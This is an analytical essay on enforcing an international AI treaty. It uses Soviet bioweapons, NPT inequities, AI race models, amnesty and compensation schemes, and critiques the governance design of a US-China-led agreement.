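The Soviet Union hid a banned biological weapons programme even though it faced no serious threat of enforcement. It was a founding party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but its leaders expanded their programme soon after signing. They set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines, and by the 1980s the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

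The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so it could not threaten to respond with them without breaking its promise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

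Soviet officials had a reason to hide their programme even without a threat, because exposure would have embarrassed their government and might have led others to rearm. Many also believed that the Americans had kept a secret programme of their own. Removing penalties from an AI agreement would therefore not guarantee openness, and it might make large secret projects easier, since a state that expects neither inspectors nor a response can risk involving thousands of people. Iraq and the Soviet Union are too different for a comparison of the two to show how much secrecy a threat adds to what a ban produces by itself.

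### Models of unsafe races

Formal models are more useful for understanding racing than secrecy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its own safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

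Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. To overtake, the follower must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower holds back if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, it accepts a 40% chance.

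If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), again with a maximum of 1. The table compares the two situations for complete enmity and μ = 2.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows capabilities | Chance of disaster if everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 61% |

More rivals make disaster more likely in both columns, because each team either has less chance of winning if it is cautious or has a smaller lead to use for precautions. Knowledge makes disaster more likely because teams that discover they are close cut their precautions.

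This model has no agreement and only one round, so it does not show that inspections would do harm under an agreement. In the repeated game between two superpowers, quicker discovery of cheating makes restraint easier to sustain. Information could therefore help while an agreement holds but do harm if the agreement collapses into an open race. Inspectors could reduce that danger by reporting whether a state is within the limits without revealing how capable its AI models are.

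In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relax the assumption that a small lead guarantees winning. In their model, it only raises the chance. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. They also find that information can increase the danger if a state learns that its rival is close behind, or reduce it if the state learns that it is far enough ahead to be careful. Publishing capabilities is thus riskiest when the race is close and a small advantage could decide it, which is how many people see the race between the United States and China.

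The models describe ideal players, but there is also some experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. Governments may not behave like the participants, but a penalty that sets a violator back without stopping it could also push it toward unsafe development.

Threatening to race if a rival cheats is also risky because the preparations may convince the rival that the race has already begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that one side's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race too. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also encourages secrecy. Secrecy would make it harder for either side to correct the misunderstanding.

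### Giving a violator a reason to stop

A threat works only if the target expects to be better off complying. Suppose a government hopes to gain 40 units by building a forbidden system and would lose 100 units in an attack. It sees a 60% chance of attack if it builds the system and a 40% chance if it complies. Complying reduces its expected loss by only 20 units, which is less than it hopes to gain by building. If the chance of attack after complying fell to 10%, complying would reduce its expected loss by 50 units, and the coalition would have deterred the project without making its threat harsher.

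Clear thresholds help provide this assurance. A government can count its chips and know that it is within a limit of 16, but it cannot be sure whether others will judge that a research project will "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Vague limits expose honest governments to punishment, which gives them a reason to hide even permitted work.

The response must also end when compliance resumes, and both sides need to agree on who moves first. In November 2026 Iran, China and Russia said that full inspections would require an end to threats and credible assurances against new attacks, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*. France, Germany, Britain and the United States maintain that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances (UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).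 The treaty supports their position, but Israel first attacked two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, so Iran has reason to doubt any assurances. Grossi has proposed "gradual, technical steps" (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)). For example, Iran might grant access to a single site in exchange for a pause in threats against that site.

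Inspections can encourage secrecy if the inspected state thinks inspectors are helping to choose targets for an attack. Iran's mission in Vienna made that claim in November. *The Jewish Press' Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) replies that openness is the best protection against attack, but 493 inspections in the year before June 2025 did not prevent the attacks on Iran that month. The MIRI draft would make the fear more reasonable, because its technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, and Article XII lets either country bomb a violator. Inspectors could instead keep the exact layout of a site to themselves unless they found a violation there.

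Amnesty would help governments that want to abandon a secret project. Suppose a new government inherits a project that is worth 10 units to it and carries an expected penalty of 18 if kept secret. Secrecy would leave the government 8 units worse off than having no project, but it would still stay silent if confessing brought a penalty of 60. With amnesty, it could give up the project without penalty. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and revealed them two years later without being punished. It had not violated the treaty, because it built the weapons before joining, but its example shows that governments can welcome a late disclosure.

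An unlimited amnesty would tempt states to cheat until inspectors were close to catching them and then confess. It should therefore end once an accuser has requested an inspection, and the state should have to surrender its hidden chips and any model trained on them. Regulators could offer companies a similar deal. Since 1993, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it to the US Justice Department has usually escaped prosecution, and applications for this leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

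The hardest condition to meet is that a state should do better by stopping its programme than by finishing it. In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the United States later restored diplomatic relations. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion in which Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, died. North Korea's government said that Libya had been tricked into disarming. NATO was responding to Gaddafi's attacks on civilians, but another government deciding whether to stop its own programme may care only that he disarmed and was later overthrown.

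An AI agreement could make holding back more attractive by sharing the benefits of advanced AI with states that do so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies that face a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race at full speed for 18 months. Removing the contest to be first closes most of the gap between racing and full coordination in every case the paper reports, although its numbers are assumptions, not forecasts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by letting companies promise in advance to donate much of any enormous profit, and finds that they would often gain by doing so.

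States would have more trouble believing such a promise, because no court could make a superpower share its winnings. They might put more trust in benefits that begin immediately, such as medical models and computing time for every complying member, than in a share of future winnings.

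## Unequal enforcement and legitimacy

A government may want an agreement to succeed and still object to how others enforce it. It may complain that the rules give some states more rights than others, that enforcers apply the same rule strictly to one state and leniently to another, or that the states punishing violations commit violations themselves. These complaints need different remedies. Rewriting a treaty can remove unequal rights, but it cannot stop a powerful state from ignoring the new text. All three problems can damage an enforcer's legitimacy, which is other governments' acceptance of its right to act even when they dislike the result.

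### Two classes of member in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT recognises a state as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons and place all its nuclear material under inspection, while the five choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors.

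In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that contained no article on disarmament. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons pressed for one and obtained Article VI, in which all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must also conclude those negotiations.

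The United States and Russia have made large cuts to their nuclear arsenals since the Cold War. But the nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Russia and the United States held 90% of them. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and when NPT members reviewed their own treaty that spring, negotiators removed a call for the two countries to start talks on replacing New START.

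The NPT Review Conference failed in May, as the previous two had. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to disagreement over disarmament, while Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) blames a deadlock over Iran. Enforcement suffered too. According to Geo News, the last draft no longer mentioned Iran's noncompliance or expressed concern about North Korea's programme.

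States that had lost patience with Article VI had already written a treaty with the same duties for everyone. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, possessing, using or threatening to use them. By December 2026, 75 states had joined and another 26 had signed, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, and the treaty binds none of them. Governments at the conference said the treaty complements the NPT, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

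### Exceptions for India and Israel

India never joined the NPT. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 the group generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to countries that did not put all their nuclear sites under inspection, except the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. In September 2008, after American lobbying, its 45 members exempted India. India kept its weapons, agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, and repeated its promise not to test.

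Supporters of the exemption said that India had broken no treaty and had not spread weapons technology, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting fewer. Critics replied that India could now buy what NPT members had given up the bomb to get. Pakistan wanted a similar deal, but the United States refused, partly because of Khan's network. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. It argues partly that India can now run its power reactors on imported fuel and save its own uranium for bombs.

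Israel has never joined the NPT either, and has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, although researchers estimate it has about 90. The Security Council's 1981 resolution on the Osirak attack also called on Israel to open its nuclear sites to inspectors. Israel did not, and the Council imposed no penalty. Many governments in the Middle East contrast this with the sanctions on Iran. The cases differ legally because only Iran promised not to build a bomb. But states have a reason to stay out of a treaty if its members face harsher enforcement than outsiders.

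The MIRI draft reduces that problem by denying advanced chips to non-parties, but it does not prevent favouritism. The United States and China could agree to overlook a useful outsider, as the suppliers did with India, and no other party could overrule them.

### Enforcers that reject the rules

Governments that distrust American enforcement often mention the invasion of Iraq over weapons Iraq did not have, and the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal while Iran was still complying with its limits. China's record is little more reassuring. It refused to take part in a case the Philippines brought under the law of the sea, and in 2016 it rejected the tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. The United States likewise rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling for Nicaragua and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

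Powerful states sometimes accept adverse rulings. The United States lifted its steel tariffs in 2003 after such a ruling, but the European Union was about to retaliate. An AI agreement should not assume that either superpower would accept a finding against itself merely because a tribunal issued it.

### Whether unfairness lowers compliance

Evidence on whether unequal rules lead states to break them is limited, partly because governments that want to break a rule have an incentive to call it unfair. In the nuclear case, resentment of unequal rules has mostly produced protest. Only North Korea has left the NPT, and the states that joined the prohibition treaty did not start building bombs. In a 2016 article, Matthew Kroenig reported no relationship between the size of the American arsenal over time and other countries' attempts to get nuclear weapons or their Security Council votes on the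 subject. Arsenal size is a crude measure of unfairness, though, since governments may care more about broken promises than about the number of warheads. Jeffrey Knopf reviewed the theoretical arguments in 2012 and expected progress on disarmament to help stop the spread of weapons only modestly.

Resentment may matter more when enforcers ask for something new. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked states to sign an additional protocol that gives its inspectors wider access. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, and Egypt has refused to sign while Israel stays outside the NPT. Brazil also wants to keep its centrifuge designs secret, which may be part of its reason.

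There is stronger evidence that states stop helping to enforce penalties they consider unfair. In 1992 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya, which had refused to hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya offered to have them tried in a neutral country, but the United States and Britain refused. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity resolved that its members would stop applying the sanctions in September unless the two governments accepted such a trial. In August the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law, and Libya surrendered the men the next April.

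The political scientist Ian Hurd argued in 2005 that Libya weakened the UN sanctions against it by using the Security Council's own language of law and fairness against the Council. Libya also courted African leaders with money, so a sense of injustice was probably not their only motive for supporting it.

Courts can also withdraw cooperation. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled a European freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a Security Council committee had listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The court objected that he had been given no chance to see or answer the evidence.

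States may obey a rule they resent if it protects them as well, but they have less reason to help penalize another state at their own expense. A coalition against a state that violates an AI agreement relies on such help. In the earlier example, the chance that all three suppliers refused to sell to the violator was 73%. If one supplier thinks the penalty is unfair and its chance of refusing falls from 90% to 60%, the chance that all three refuse drops to 49%.

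### A council of two

The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because it forbids superintelligence to every party, including the United States and China. American and Chinese companies would also lose the most business. In a 2025 study of 500 AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China. The draft also requires Executive Council members to pay for the coalition's regular budget.

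But the limits would also preserve today's ranking of countries in AI. Companies could keep using models they had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement began, while a country without such a model could not train one. Article XIII gives parties no access to models they did not train unless the owner allows it. The agreement's start date would therefore work rather like the NPT's 1967 cut-off.

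The two founders would also control the rules. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them. Other parties may recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council need not adopt their recommendations. Kenya could sign an agreement that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and later be bound by a limit of 10^23 without having voted on it. Each founder could also block any finding against itself.

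Critics already make this complaint about the talks between Washington and Beijing, although the talks have produced no binding rules. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) warns that a US-China dialogue about stability could become an effort to write rules for everyone else. Southeast Asian countries are preparing to use American and Chinese models in finance and public services but have no seat at the talks, according to The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026).

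*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls instead for a body open to UN members, and for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted model testing. Some countries that could lose from a duopoly, including India, Japan, South Korea and Britain, were not among the first signatories. The Tribune suggests that India wants to keep its options open, and that competition between the superpowers for foreign customers may give such countries some bargaining power.

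Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it gives power over the agreement to the countries that already have power over AI, and because it can change the rules quickly when few governments have to agree. The history of cyber security supports both points. UN experts began discussing norms for cyberspace in 2004 and agreed on 11 voluntary ones in 2015, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The article concludes that such norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part, and that a process requiring consensus is too slow for AI. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch doubts that any worldwide agreement would be quick enough. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, it told reporters that negotiations would take years while companies carried on, and it wants governments to enforce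 existing laws first.

The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, because the voting rule matters as much as the number of members. Suppose each member has an independent 90% chance of supporting action against a violator. Two members who must both agree will act 81% of the time, ten members who must all agree 35% of the time, and ten members who decide by majority more than 99% of the time. A larger council would still need longer to share intelligence and might leak it. But if the United States or China were accused, a council of those two would be the slowest, because the accused could block action indefinitely. The argument from capability is stronger, because neither country is likely to join a body whose majority could order inspections of its laboratories.

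### Remedies and what they cost in speed

**Independent review** would let judges from other countries decide whether an enforcement act was lawful. A review before the act could take too long. The MIRI draft's clarification and access periods already take up six of the seven days that 1,600 hidden chips need for a forbidden run, so even two days of hearings would let the run finish. A review afterwards would not delay enforcement, but it could not undo an air strike.

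The Security Council adopted a form of later review under pressure from cases like Kadi's. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson to examine complaints from people on its al-Qaeda sanctions list. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions end after 60 days unless every member of the committee votes to keep them or the Council takes over the case. Most people who complained have had their names removed, although a case usually takes at least six months.

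An AI agreement could copy the voting rule. If a panel ruled that an American strike was unjustified, the ruling would stand unless both the United States and China voted to reject it, and China would have little reason to do so. The United States could still ignore the ruling, but other governments would know that the panel had found the strike unjustified.

**Equal triggers** would attach the same response to the same act, whoever committed it. Article II of the draft already contains one. It presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser need not guess at the motives of friends or enemies. Another would be for a state's chip licences to lapse automatically when it expels inspectors, which would save time because no council vote is needed. A written threshold might also have prevented the suspicion that the IAEA's Board excused South Korea's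 secret uranium work because South Korea was an American ally.

Like any automatic response, an equal trigger can penalize a state for an honest mistake. The harm would also be unequal, since a country with its own chip factories would recover much sooner than one without. To protect themselves, the superpowers might also insist on loose triggers for everyone.

The rules for amendments could give other states a voice. The 1987 Montreal Protocol let members tighten its limits only with the support of states that accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, a rule that favoured rich countries. India and China stayed out. In 1990 the members changed the rule to require a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, though the fund may have mattered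 more to them than the voting rule.

Changes to the ozone limits normally take effect six months after members are notified. That delay would matter for AI because algorithms keep improving. If their efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could after six months achieve what used to take about 1.7 × 10^24. The draft already lets the head of the technical body tighten limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency. If those changes stayed in force until all the parties had voted, every party could have a say without the tighter limits lapsing in the meantime. Small states would also need their own experts, because a vote is of little use to a government that cannot evaluate a model. Several small states could share a testing centre.

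**Compensation** would help people whom enforcers harm by mistake. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan. American officials said a soil sample contained a nerve gas ingredient, but outside experts and some American officials doubted the evidence. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the Council did not. The owner sued in American courts, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed his case because it considered the choice of military targets a matter for the president. Articles XI and XII of the MIRI draft provide no compensation for the owner of a data centre that a party destroys by mistake.

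Compensation would also make attackers more careful. In the earlier example, a mistaken strike did 60 units of harm and a missed violation did 20, so a strike was justified only if the state was at least 75% likely to be guilty. A government that ignored most of the harm to foreigners, and counted only 5 units, would attack at 20%. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would wait for 75% again. Gathering the extra evidence would delay its response, which would be dangerous if the target really was about to finish a forbidden run. Paying from a common fund would avoid the delay and get money to victims sooner, but it would remove most of the attacker's reason for care. The attacker could instead pay half when its evidence had been reasonable, with the fund paying the rest, and pay all of it when an independent panel found that it had been reckless.
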